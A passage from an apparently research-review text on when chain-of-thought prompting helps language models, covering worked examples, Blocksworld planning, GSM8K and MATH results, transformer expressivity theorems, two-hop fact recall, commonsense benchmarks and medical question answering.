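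Much of that benefit didn't require an example. Headings that named the word, its last letter and the answer so far raised accuracy by 47.6 points, about two thirds of the one-shot increase. The model could evidently often carry out the steps once the prompt specified which ones to write. Both tasks are symbolic. Jin and Lu used a single example for each, so the result doesn't show how well a different example would have worked.

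A procedure that a model copies successfully may still fail on problems slightly unlike the example. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, tested this with Blocksworld, a planning problem in which a program moves blocks one at a time until they form the required stacks. Blocksworld is symbolic, since its rules are exact and software can check any plan. The researchers wrote few-shot prompts that ranged from a general account of why a plan is valid to a narrow procedure for building one stack from blocks on a table. They then gave all the prompts the same 261 problems of the narrow kind:

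| Prompt | GPT-4 (%) | GPT-4-Turbo (%) | Claude 3 Opus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, direct answer | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| Zero-shot, "let's think step by step" | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Few-shot, general account of valid plans | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Few-shot, procedure for any Blocksworld problem | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Few-shot, procedure for building one stack | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

The general account was nearly useless and lowered the scores of two models, although every step in it was correct. The procedures helped a great deal. On these 261 problems, the procedure for any Blocksworld problem did almost as well as the narrow one with GPT-4, and better with Claude 3 Opus. Stechly and colleagues' conclusion that chain of thought works only when the examples closely match the problem is therefore too strong for this set.

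The results for larger problems support the conclusion better. The examples showed stacks of two or three blocks, and accuracy fell sharply as the required stack grew towards 20, even though the same procedure works for every height. Accuracy at joining the last letters of words declined in the same way as the lists grew longer. Averaged over all lengths, GPT-4-Turbo scored 51.1 percent with worked examples and 52.5 percent with "let's think step by step" alone. Coin flips were the exception, with accuracy staying above 90 percent until there were 31 steps.

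One explanation is that small errors build up over a long solution. Stechly and colleagues tested this with arithmetic expressions made of single-digit sums. Five models answered all 118 possible sums correctly, but accuracy collapsed in the model they tested on long expressions. They argue that the model never learned the procedure from the examples. Perfect scores on isolated sums don't quite prove this, because in a long expression a model can also choose the wrong pair of numbers to combine.

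*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) also found that models shown worked planning examples tended to imitate the examples' style without reaching a correct plan. Newer models may depend less on such examples. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reproduces a summary of a Gemini model's reasoning about a large Blocksworld problem, in which the model identifies the seven blocks it must clear before it can move another. The paper suggests that the model recognised the towers from prior knowledge of Blocksworld.

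### Newer models need examples less

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that worked examples no longer improved strong models' performance in mathematics. They tested models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral series on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box, so even the zero-shot condition used chain-of-thought prompting.

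In most comparisons, eight examples did no better than none, whichever of seven methods the researchers used to choose them. The examples seemed to help on GSM8K at first because the scoring program read the last number in each response, which wasn't always the boxed answer. When the researchers corrected the program, the advantage disappeared. Before the correction, they had also tested replacing parts of the examples with "xxx". Accuracy fell as they replaced more, but examples that kept only the closing phrase "So the answer is" still helped.

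Better examples made only a small difference. Solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 or by Qwen2.5-Max usually worked better than ordinary examples, and occasionally beat the zero-shot prompt. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" rarely hurt performance much, which suggests that the models were largely ignoring them. Cheng and colleagues think these models had already absorbed step-by-step solutions in training. Older and weaker models, such as Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B, still improved significantly with examples under the corrected scoring.

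The eight examples changed which questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly but barely changed its accuracy. Of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K, the model got 91 wrong both with and without the examples, 92 only without them, and 91 only with them. The examples changed the outcome on 183 questions, for a net gain of one correct answer. By the paired calculation for small gains, the 95 percent interval for their effect on accuracy runs from about −1.9 to +2.1 percentage points.

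Cheng and colleagues tested only mathematics, but Sprague and colleagues found much the same across a wider set of tasks. In an appendix, they report that few-shot chain of thought performed similarly to zero-shot and that examples had little effect on which datasets benefited. Adding worked examples did not make chain of thought help with commonsense questions, for instance. The exception was a semi-symbolic part of MuSR, in which the model reads a story and assigns people to jobs.

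Examples can also mislead reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that when an example shared many words with the new question, these models often treated the two as equivalent and copied the example's intermediate steps or even its conclusion. They also missed useful ideas in examples that looked different. A materials example could easily lead to copying, since a question about grain size in another context would share most of its vocabulary.

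### One example on non-symbolic tasks

Very little of this evidence concerns a single worked example on a non-symbolic task. Jin and Lu's one-shot tests used coin flips and last letters, and Cheng and colleagues' one-shot condition used mathematics. Apart from the short mysteries and puzzles that Sprague and colleagues used, none of these studies tested exactly one worked example on a scientific, causal or commonsense question. Ariel and colleagues list 25 published claims about which models benefit from a prompting or inference strategy and describe none of the comparisons as one-shot.

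The closest substitute for one-shot evidence is few-shot evidence, which is mixed. With code-davinci-002, Jin and Lu found that replacing answer-only examples with ordinary chain-of-thought examples lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 82.3 to 77.9 percent but raised it on StrategyQA from 67.1 to 73.2 percent. They suggest that commonsense questions have no fixed pattern for answering them, so examples can't make up for missing knowledge.

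One chain-of-thought example for StrategyQA asks whether a pear would sink in water. The reasoning gives a pear's density, notes that objects less dense than water float, and concludes that the pear would not sink. Another example asks whether a llama could give birth twice during a six-month war, and compares the length of the war with that of a llama's pregnancy. Both examples show the model that it should recall a relevant fact and apply it, but neither helps it decide which fact is relevant to the next question. A one-shot prompt would include only one such example.

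### The choice of example

With one example in the prompt, any feature of that example can affect the result, including its topic, length, wording and answer. In a sorting task, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh replaced the single-digit numbers in their few-shot examples with numbers above 10 and kept the procedure the same. Accuracy rose from 60.6 to 80.0 percent. If they had tried only one set of examples, they could have reported a gain over direct answers of either 14.6 or 34.0 points.

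The example's answer can also bias the model. Stechly and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were more likely to answer A if every example had the answer A. A few-shot prompt can include examples with different answers, but a one-shot prompt for a yes-or-no test can show only "yes" or only "no".

To measure the average effect, an evaluator can test many randomly drawn examples individually, much as Ariel and colleagues did with prompt templates. The pool of examples should be separate from the test questions, and each example should appear in both versions of the prompt. On yes-or-no tests, half the examples should have the answer "yes".

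Suppose the true gain varies from one example to another with a standard deviation of τ. If an evaluator tests K examples, divides N questions among them, and the two versions of the prompt disagree on a fraction d of the questions, the standard error of the average gain is approximately

√(τ²/K + d/N).

If τ = 4 points, d = 20 percent and N = 1,000, the standard error with one example is √(0.0016 + 0.0002), or 4.2 points, and the 95 percent interval extends about 8.3 points either way. Adding questions hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 4 points. Splitting the same 1,000 questions among 25 examples, with 40 for each, reduces the standard error to 1.6 points and the interval to 3.2 points either way.

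Forty questions per example are too few to show how much the gain varies between examples. Each example's measured gain would have a standard error of about 7 points, which would hide a true spread of 4 points. Someone who plans to use a single example needs to know that spread, and measuring it takes closer to 1,000 questions per example. The gain measured for the best example in such a test will be partly due to luck, so it should be measured again on new questions.

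For questions about mechanisms, the evaluator should also record whether the example and the test question involve the same mechanism. If an example about grain boundaries helps with other questions about dislocations but not with questions about glass, it has supplied facts rather than a general way to explain materials.

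## Why written steps help in mathematics and formal logic

A worked example can show a model which steps to write, but the steps raise accuracy only if they let the model work out something it would get wrong in a direct answer. In mathematics and formal logic, they mostly do this by splitting a long calculation into parts short enough for the model to get right.

### A fixed amount of work for each token

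Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns every token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention collects information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network then processes it. Each layer processes all positions in parallel. But a layer can only use what the layers below it have produced, so the number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another before the model produces the next token. Llama 3 8B, for example, uses the same 32 layers for every token, whether the question is easy or hard.

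A simple problem fits within this limit. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) examined the layers of Llama 3 8B as it answered one-step word problems directly. The model identified the operation, such as addition, around layers 13 and 14, and calculated the result around layer 18. When the researchers replaced one layer's output on a 5 + 3 problem with the output from a subtraction problem, the model's answer changed from 8 to 2.

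A long calculation can need more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform. Writing a token gets around this because the token goes back in at the bottom of the stack, where every layer can work on it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. In the cafeteria problem, once the model has written that 3 apples remain, it can use the whole stack to add 6 to 3. The written text has to include the intermediate result, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that replacing the steps with a row of dots did no better than a direct answer.

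### What the theorems say

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out which problems a transformer can solve when it may write a given number of tokens before its answer. The number grows with n, the length of the input:

| Tokens before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve |
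| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, and some others |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows as a fixed power of n |

A finite-state machine reads its input one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed set. Following a ball under five shuffled cups is such a task, with the ball's position as the state. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the transformer writes down the new state after every symbol. Attention then fetches the next symbol, and the layer's small network combines it with the state just written.

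Without written states, a transformer can't follow every such machine through inputs of any length. This limit assumes that circuits with a fixed number of layers are weaker than circuits whose number of layers can grow slowly with the input, which most complexity theorists accept but no one has proved. The positive results also assume slight changes to the standard transformer design.

Li and colleagues proved a similar result for transformers that store numbers with a fixed number of digits. If a circuit of T simple logic gates can solve a problem, such a transformer can solve it by writing about T tokens, one for each gate's output. For example, it can determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s by writing down whether the count so far is "odd" or "even" as it goes through the string. It can't do this for sufficiently long strings without writing these intermediate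 tokens.

Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on several such problems. In one, the model had to combine a long series of rearrangements of five items. Direct answers were usually right about 20 percent of the time, no better than guessing, while models with enough layers solved the problem when they used written steps. Models trained to predict the same intermediate results, but never given them back as input, did worse, so the benefit didn't come only from the extra information in training.

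These theorems say little about whether "think step by step" will help with a question in ordinary language:

- The limits on direct answers concern inputs that can grow without bound. A CommonsenseQA question is a sentence or two long, and nothing in the theorems prevents a model with dozens of layers from answering it directly.
- The positive results show that suitable parameters exist. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that training may not find them, and a prompt can't change the parameters at all.
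- The theorems treat a problem as a fixed rule that gives the correct answer for each input. More sequential steps can't supply a fact about rivers or metals that the model never learned.

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) confirm in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that transformers with a chain of thought are strictly more powerful than those without one. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) also covers transformers that get extra steps by running through their layers repeatedly before writing anything.

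### Planning and execution in one problem

The theorems treat every step alike, but solving a word problem involves two kinds of work, which Sprague and colleagues call planning and execution. Planning corresponds to the function f in their definition of a symbolic task, and execution corresponds to the solver.

One example comes from GSM8K. Courtney says there were 48 people, but Kelly says Courtney overstated the number by 20 percent. If Kelly is right, how many people were there?

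| Step | Kind of work |
|---|---|
| Courtney's figure is 48, and the true number is unknown | Planning |
| The overstatement is 20 percent of the true number, so 48 = true number × (1 + 0.20) | Planning |
| True number = 48 / (1 + 0.20) | Planning |
| 1 + 0.20 = 1.2 | Execution |
| 48 / 1.2 = 40 | Execution |

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. A model that takes 20 percent off Courtney's figure will calculate 48 × 0.8 = 38.4, and using a calculator would not fix the error because the arithmetic is right. The division between the two kinds of work also depends on the solver. A plan written as a Python program has to contain the rearranged formula from the third step, whereas an equation solver could do the rearranging itself.

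### Separating the plan from the calculation

To find out which kind of work benefits from a chain of thought, Sprague and colleagues compared five few-shot methods:

- the model answers directly;
- it writes an ordinary chain of thought;
- it writes a formal plan and then gives the answer at once;
- it writes a formal plan and then works through it in writing;
- it writes a formal plan, and an external program runs it.

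For mathematics, the plan was a Python program, which an interpreter ran. For logic, it was a set of logical formulas, which went to the automated theorem prover Z3. GSM8K-Hard consists of GSM8K problems with larger numbers. ContextHub and FOLIO test logical reasoning in English, and ContextHub separates deductive questions (what follows from the premises) from abductive ones (what would explain an observation).

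The table gives the average accuracy of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o mini:

| Few-shot accuracy (%) | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Plan, then direct answer | Plan, then written solution | Plan, then external solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 26.1 | 83.2 | 27.9 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| GSM8K-Hard | 8.1 | 38.2 | 10.4 | 38.1 | 60.1 |
| ContextHub, deductive | 44.1 | 61.5 | 52.8 | 60.8 | 83.9 |
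| ContextHub, abductive | 44.0 | 50.8 | 51.3 | 55.2 | 69.7 |
| FOLIO | 62.3 | 63.3 | 60.8 | 63.4 | 58.9 |

*ContextHub figures are for its easier level.*

On GSM8K, a plan alone raised accuracy by 1.8 points, and working through the plan in writing added another 49.7. Writing out the work helped this much because the models could often write a correct program but not carry it out in a single pass.

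The evidence for this is weaker in logic. On the deductive ContextHub questions, the plan alone added 8.7 points and the written solution another 7.9. The models also differed a lot. The plan raised Llama 3.1 8B from 23.0 to 55.8 percent but lowered Mistral 7B from 59.2 to 45.8 percent. On FOLIO, there was hardly any gain.

An external solver can do better still because it doesn't make mistakes in execution. If a model gets each written step right 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten steps of a ten-step solution right only about 60 percent of the time. An interpreter carries out ten steps as reliably as one. Sprague and colleagues call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation to such solvers".

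The solver's advantage depends on how hard the execution is. On GSM8K, where the numbers are small, three of the four models did slightly better with an ordinary chain of thought than with the interpreter. On GSM8K-Hard, the interpreter beat written solutions by 22 points. But accuracy with the interpreter was 21 points lower on GSM8K-Hard than on GSM8K. An interpreter multiplies large numbers as easily as small ones, so the drop must come from worse programs or from problems with the test.

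A solver also needs a plan it can run. On FOLIO, between 17 and 47 percent of plans failed to run, depending on the model, and the researchers replaced each failure with a random guess. GPT-4o mini scored 62.6 percent with the solver and 70.4 percent with a chain of thought. FOLIO questions have three possible answers, so if a third of the guesses were right, the plans that ran were correct about 72 percent of the time. Those plans may have been for easier questions, but most of the solver's disadvantage probably came from mistakes in translating English into formulas.

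Cheng, Cao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about GSM8K with zero-shot prompts. They tested writing an expression separately from evaluating it, for instance by asking only for a formula for what someone earns in y minutes at x dollars an hour. Across four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 series, chain of thought added an average of 58.7 points for evaluating a given expression, 17.6 for writing one with numbers, and 6.7 for writing one with letters instead. The small gain doesn't mean that the models had mastered planning, since Llama 3 8B wrote a correct formula with letters for only 45.7 percent of the problems.

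### Joining facts that rarely appear together

In *Why think step by step?*, Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) offer a different explanation, which doesn't require any calculation. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Wikipedia's page on France names Paris as the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages directly link France's capital to its climate. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use two connections it has often seen instead of one it has rarely seen.

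In general, suppose that a model has seen A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. If A tells us nothing more about C once we know B, the missing probability follows from the two familiar ones:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A),

where the sum covers the possible values of B. Each time the model writes a value for B and continues from it, it draws one sample from this sum.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that going through B gives a less biased estimate when the variables form a chain, the training data contain only neighbouring pairs, and the training objective pulls the model towards treating all values as equally likely. For variables that never appeared together, this pull alone determines the direct estimate. If C has two values and the true probability of one of them is 0.9, the direct estimate is 0.5, which is off by 0.4. The estimate through B is a weighted average of the true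 value and 0.5. If the true value has a weight of 0.6, the result is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is off by 0.16.

The researchers tested the idea on small transformers trained from scratch. Each model learned about an artificial world of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which influenced others. Most training samples showed only a few closely connected variables. The researchers kept certain strongly related pairs from appearing together in training, then asked the model to estimate one variable in a pair from the other.

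Writing values for the variables in between made these estimates more accurate, but writing values for irrelevant variables didn't help. When the samples showed nearly all the variables at once, steps didn't substantially improve accuracy. Direct estimates were also almost perfect for pairs of variables that had appeared together in the local samples. If the variables that appeared together had little influence on each other, the models never learned reliable relationships to combine.

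Prystawski and colleagues point out that this account fits zero-shot prompts best, because their models saw no worked examples. The account also assumes that the model has learned every link. If the model doesn't know that Paris is the capital of France, asking for steps won't help.

### Splitting one large choice into small ones

Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, explain the gain by the number of possible answers. They treat answering as a choice among m options and argue that the probability of error grows as

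error ∝ m^(2/d) × D^(−1/d),

where D is the number of training examples and d is the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. More options hurt twice. Each option has fewer training examples, so a new question is further from the nearest similar one. The options also lie closer together, so the model has to distinguish finer differences. Each effect contributes a factor of m^(1/d).

Suppose a task has N possible answers and a chain of thought reaches one of them through n choices with m options each, so that N = mⁿ. Ignoring a factor common to both methods, the error is N^(2/d) for a direct answer and at most n × m^(2/d) for the chain. If d = 4 and N = 10,000, the direct answer has a relative error of 100. The chain's upper bound is 20 for two choices with 100 options each, 12.6 for four choices with 10 options each, and 14.2 for eight choices with about 3 options each. The bound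 rises again at eight choices because each extra choice is another chance to go wrong.

Steps increase the error when there are few possible answers. With four, the relative error is 2 for a direct answer and 2.8 for two choices between two options. By these formulas, splitting a choice helps only if N is greater than 2ᵈ. This threshold is 16 for d = 4 but about a million for d = 20, so the prediction depends heavily on d, which is difficult to measure in a real model.

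Small transformers trained on artificial tasks behaved as the analysis predicts. They made the fewest errors when every step offered the same number of options, and extra steps made them less accurate when that number was small. Evidence from full-sized models is weaker. Nadgir and colleagues used different prompts to vary how much Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote on GSM8K and MATH-500, and found the fewest errors at intermediate lengths. They accept that this doesn't prove a best length exists. Their analysis also assumes that the model can already recognise plausible next steps, so it may not apply to open-ended tasks such as creative writing.

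### Several steps with nothing to calculate

Consider the question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" It takes two steps, because the model has to identify the spouse before it can find the birthplace, but there is nothing to calculate. The four accounts predict different things about whether written steps will help:

| Account | Prediction for the question about Russ's spouse |
|---|---|
| Sequential computation | A direct answer should be possible, since two steps fit within dozens of layers. It fails if the model stores the birthplace in lower layers than the marriage and so looks for it too early. |
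| Planning and execution | Little gain, because carrying out the plan only means recalling two facts. |
| Facts seen together | A large gain if training texts never connected Russ with the city, and little gain if they did. |
| Smaller choices | No clear gain, because picking one spouse out of hundreds of people is no easier than picking one city out of hundreds. |

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) ran this test with invented people, so no model could have seen the answers before. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on separate statements about who married whom and where each spouse was born. The training also included examples of two-step questions about other people, with and without written reasoning. On new questions, with no examples in the prompt, all four models did well when they wrote out the steps. When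 they answered directly, they did no better than chance, although they could recall each fact separately.

Written steps can therefore help a lot on a task that needs no calculation, so difficult execution can't be the only reason they help. The order of the layers that store the two facts doesn't explain the result either. If it were the only obstacle, the facts would be in the right order about half the time, and direct answers would be right equally often. Forcing Llama 3 8B to store the first fact in lower layers than the second didn't help.

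The account based on facts seen together explains the results better. Direct answers succeeded when the two facts had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt, but they also often succeeded when one fact was invented and the other was well known. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often say directly who created Kevin's favourite language, although no text had connected Kevin with Python's creator. Seeing the facts together therefore helps but is not always necessary.

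Models seem to find it hard to learn to combine facts without writing out the step that connects them. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that its transformers began to answer simple two-step questions directly only in the largest training runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of text. Even then, most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came before the question.

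By this reasoning, written steps should help little with the question about metal grains, because textbooks routinely discuss small grains, dislocations and strength together. Steps could help more with an unfamiliar alloy. Suppose one paper reports that a heat treatment makes the alloy's grains grow, and the model has learned from textbooks that larger grains usually make a metal weaker. Writing "the grains have grown" would connect the two facts and suggest that the treatment weakens the alloy.

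## Common sense, factual knowledge and medicine

The gain from written steps is close to zero on most tests of common sense and factual knowledge, even though such steps should help with many questions that need no calculation if they help a model connect facts that rarely appear together. Much of the evidence comes from Sprague and colleagues, who first collected other researchers' results and then ran their own experiments.

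### Results from 110 papers

Sprague and colleagues started with all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of these, 516 mentioned chain of thought at least twice, and 110 compared it with direct answers for the same model and dataset. Those 110 papers contained 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. The researchers sorted the tasks into 14 categories by their descriptions, without considering how well models did on them.

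The average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 points for symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logical reasoning. For all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8 percent with chain of thought and 56.1 percent without it. Sprague and colleagues don't count this 0.7-point gain as a success because chain of thought uses more computing.

When a paper had tried several prompts, they took the best one for each method, whether zero-shot or few-shot. The averages therefore mix zero-shot and few-shot results and don't isolate the effect of one-shot prompts. Many of the direct answers may also have contained reasoning, since Ariel and colleagues found that most published comparisons did not prevent it.

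### Twenty datasets and fourteen models

In their own experiments, Sprague and colleagues ran 14 models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 20 datasets. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The table gives zero-shot averages. "Soft reasoning" is their name for tasks that rely on common sense and ordinary language but need more than a simple inference.

| Category | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Gain (points) |
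|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

The commonsense figure combines five datasets with different results. The average gain was 4.3 points on StrategyQA and 2.3 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model knows what a word such as "it" refers to. The average gain was about zero on PIQA, and average scores fell by 1.3 points on both CommonsenseQA and SiQA, which asks about social situations. Without StrategyQA, the average gain for common sense is zero.

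In the knowledge category, most of the gain came from MMLU Pro, a harder version of the exam benchmark MMLU, where models gained 10.3 points on average. The average gain was 0.8 points on the school science questions of ARC Easy and 2.5 on the harder ARC Challenge. The ARC Challenge average may be too high, because the scoring program failed to find an answer in 10.0 percent of GPT-4o mini's direct responses and in none of its chain-of-thought responses. GPT-4o mini had the largest gain on that benchmark, 10.7 points.

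Nearly all these tests have short or multiple-choice answers. BiGGen Bench asks for free-form responses, so it is closer to the question about metal grains. Sprague and colleagues told each model to plan its response first, then had GPT-4o mini grade only the response. The share of responses that earned at least 4 out of 5 rose by 12.1 percentage points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell by 23.7 for Qwen 2 7B. The average gain across all 14 models was 0.8 percentage points. The benchmark covers many kinds of request, including some mathematics, so these results are weak evidence about explanations.

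Outside mathematics and formal logic, 59 of the 182 comparisons showed a gain that met the strict significance threshold. MMLU and MMLU Pro accounted for 26 of them.

### The equals-sign test

MMLU covers subjects from law to physics, so a gain on it could come from calculation or from better use of knowledge. To separate the two, Sprague and colleagues checked whether an equals sign appeared in either the question or the model's chain-of-thought response. They calculated how much of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared.

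They report that such questions accounted for as much as 95 percent of the gain on MMLU. That figure is near the top of a wide range, which includes 94 percent for Llama 3.1 70B, 58 percent for GPT-4o and only 10 percent for Llama 2 7B. For all 14 models together, the share was 57 percent on MMLU and 89 percent on MMLU Pro.

Only about a tenth of MMLU questions fell into the equals-sign group. Chain of thought raised scores by an average of about 21 points on those questions and 1.7 points on the rest.

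The test has a weakness, because the model's own output helps decide which group a question falls into. Suppose two models answer the same chemistry question. One writes "moles = mass / molar mass" and gets it right, while the other reasons in words and gets it wrong. The success counts towards the equals-sign group and the failure towards the other. This sorting can exaggerate the contrast, and it can't be used to predict whether chain of thought will help with a new question before a model answers it. Sprague and colleagues tried several ways of making that prediction, and those that also used the model's response worked best. They also found that the equals sign mattered by training a classifier on part of the same two benchmarks, so the test was not fully independent.

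Sorting questions by subject avoids the main problem, because a question's subject doesn't depend on the response. For Llama 3.1 8B, chain of thought removed the largest share of errors in two MMLU subjects, elementary mathematics, where accuracy rose from 46.8 to 88.4 percent, and high-school mathematics, where it rose from 39.6 to 71.5 percent. For Llama 3.1 70B, medical genetics came second, but the rise from 93 to 97 percent was a net change of four questions out of 100. These results support the conclusion that most of the benefit is on mathematical questions, but they don't rule out a gain of a percentage point or two on others.

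### Do the exceptions contain hidden symbolic steps?

StrategyQA is the clearest exception among the commonsense tests, with significant gains for 10 of the 14 models. Sprague and colleagues point out that its makers designed the questions to reward breaking a problem into steps. But those steps are hardly symbolic; in the question about the pear, for example, the comparison is trivial once the reasoning includes density. The gain more likely comes from joining familiar facts than from carrying out a difficult calculation.

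The gain also varied by model. In zero-shot tests, Mistral 7B gained 10.3 points, while GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash each lost between 1 and 3. Gemma 2 9B gained 7.3, but the scoring program found no answer in 11.7 percent of its direct responses, compared with 0.3 percent of its chain-of-thought responses. The responses with no detected answer account for the whole gain if they were counted as wrong but would otherwise have been right as often as the others.

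MuSR has a symbolic structure because its makers wrote the rules before the stories. GPT-4o's zero-shot accuracy on the murder mysteries rose from 70.8 to 87.6 percent with chain-of-thought prompting, but the written steps probably helped it more with inferring motive, means and opportunity from the story than with applying the rule.

MuSR is also the one dataset in these experiments with a one-shot prompt. Besides the mysteries, it has stories about where a person would look for an object that someone else may have moved, and stories about how to divide people between jobs. These are the average results for the nine models that took both versions of the test:

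| Part of MuSR | Zero-shot direct (%) | Zero-shot chain of thought (%) | Zero-shot gain (points) | One-shot direct (%) | One-shot chain of thought (%) | One-shot gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 60.3 | 69.7 | 9.4 | 62.1 | 69.2 | 7.1 |
| Object placements | 50.9 | 57.7 | 6.8 | 49.7 | 63.7 | 14.0 |
| Team allocations | 55.3 | 50.3 | −5.1 | 52.4 | 62.4 | 10.0 |

*Gains come from unrounded averages.*

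One-shot chain of thought raised average accuracy on all three semi-symbolic tasks. The worked example made the most difference for team allocations, where it added 12.1 points to chain-of-thought accuracy and turned the average effect of chain of thought from a loss into a gain. Sprague and colleagues suggest that the last step of this task is hard to describe in an instruction and clearer in an example. In that step, the model has to add up scores for skill and teamwork and choose the highest total. The example did not improve chain-of-thought accuracy on the murder mysteries, which need no arithmetic.

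The effect varied widely between models. On MuSR's team allocation questions, one-shot chain of thought raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score from 54.4 to 90.0 percent but lowered Qwen 2 72B's from 66.4 to 56.0 percent. Each part of MuSR has only about 250 questions, and the researchers used one prompt for each part, so a different example might have produced a different gain.

The explanations for some other exceptions look more like attempts to save the theory. The collected published results include large gains on questions about legal argument in civil procedure. Sprague and colleagues classify these questions as related to logic, mathematics or symbols, but the only reason they give is that the task needs substantial reasoning ability, which is true of many non-symbolic tasks. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) still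 describes the value of chain of thought in legal reasoning as unclear.

Another exception was Moral Scenarios, a part of MMLU where each question asks for two separate moral judgements. Sprague and colleagues describe this as a symbolic combination of two simpler questions. That explanation does not account for MuSiQue, where models lost an average of 1.2 points even though every question requires them to combine several facts. Sprague and colleagues classed the logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, as soft reasoning, although these are closer still to formal logic. The average gain on them was only 2.1 points, but many models scored near the level of guessing, so the puzzles may have been too hard for reasoning steps to help.

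Sprague and colleagues leave other exceptions unexplained. ScienceQA mixes natural and social science, and without results for each subject, it is unclear whether its gain came from calculation. Chain of thought also helped models state how confident they are and judge, in CommitmentBank, whether a speaker is committed to the truth of a statement. A fairer test of the theory would have people rate how symbolic each task is before anyone measures the gain.

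### Recalling a single fact

Two newer papers suggest that reasoning can help even with plain factual knowledge. Both study questions that need only one fact, such as where the band Oasis played its first show. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that switching on Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning improved its recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models had stored but failed to recall directly, compared with 5 to 15 percent of the facts they had not stored.

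*Thinking to Recall* (2026) proposes two reasons why reasoning can help a model recall facts. The extra tokens would give the model more computation regardless of their content, and writing down related facts would make the right answer easier to retrieve. The second depends on those facts being true. Accuracy improved when the researchers favoured reasoning traces that contained factual statements, none of them invented.

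These gains come from built-in reasoning in recent models, so they don't show that adding "think step by step" would have had the same effect on the models of 2024. The format of the questions may also matter. MMLU and ARC list the correct answer among the options, so a model only has to recognise it. Reasoning has more room to improve recall when the model has to produce the answer itself, such as the venue of a concert.

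### Medical questions

Medicine is a useful test because it combines factual recall with judgement about individual patients. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* (Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, 2026) compared five of Google's open-weight models. Three were general Gemma 3 models with 1, 4 and 27 billion parameters, and two were MedGemma versions with extra medical training.

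The models answered 7,663 multiple-choice questions from MIRAGE, a collection of biomedical tests, and 655 questions from Israeli medical board exams. They also answered 1,000 PubMedQA questions about research findings, both with and without the abstract that contains the answer. The paper describes no worked examples in the prompts, so the results appear to be zero-shot.

| Gain (points) | MIRAGE | Board exams | PubMedQA, no abstract | PubMedQA, with abstract |
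|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | −6.9 | −6.9 | −22.2 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −3.9 | −1.7 | −4.1 | 4.4 |
| MedGemma 4B | −0.6 | −0.4 | −9.2 | −16.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.1 | 5.5 | −3.1 | 8.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 1.8 | 6.4 | −8.0 | 2.7 |

Chain of thought helped the larger models on MIRAGE and the board exams and hurt the smallest. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula conclude that a model needs a certain size to reason coherently. With chain of thought, the 1B model scored 27.7 percent on MIRAGE, about what random guessing would score on that mix of questions. But when the researchers kept asking it to continue until it had written about 1,000 words, it scored 46.2 percent, 11.6 points above its direct answers, so the low score doesn't show that it was too small to benefit from reasoning.

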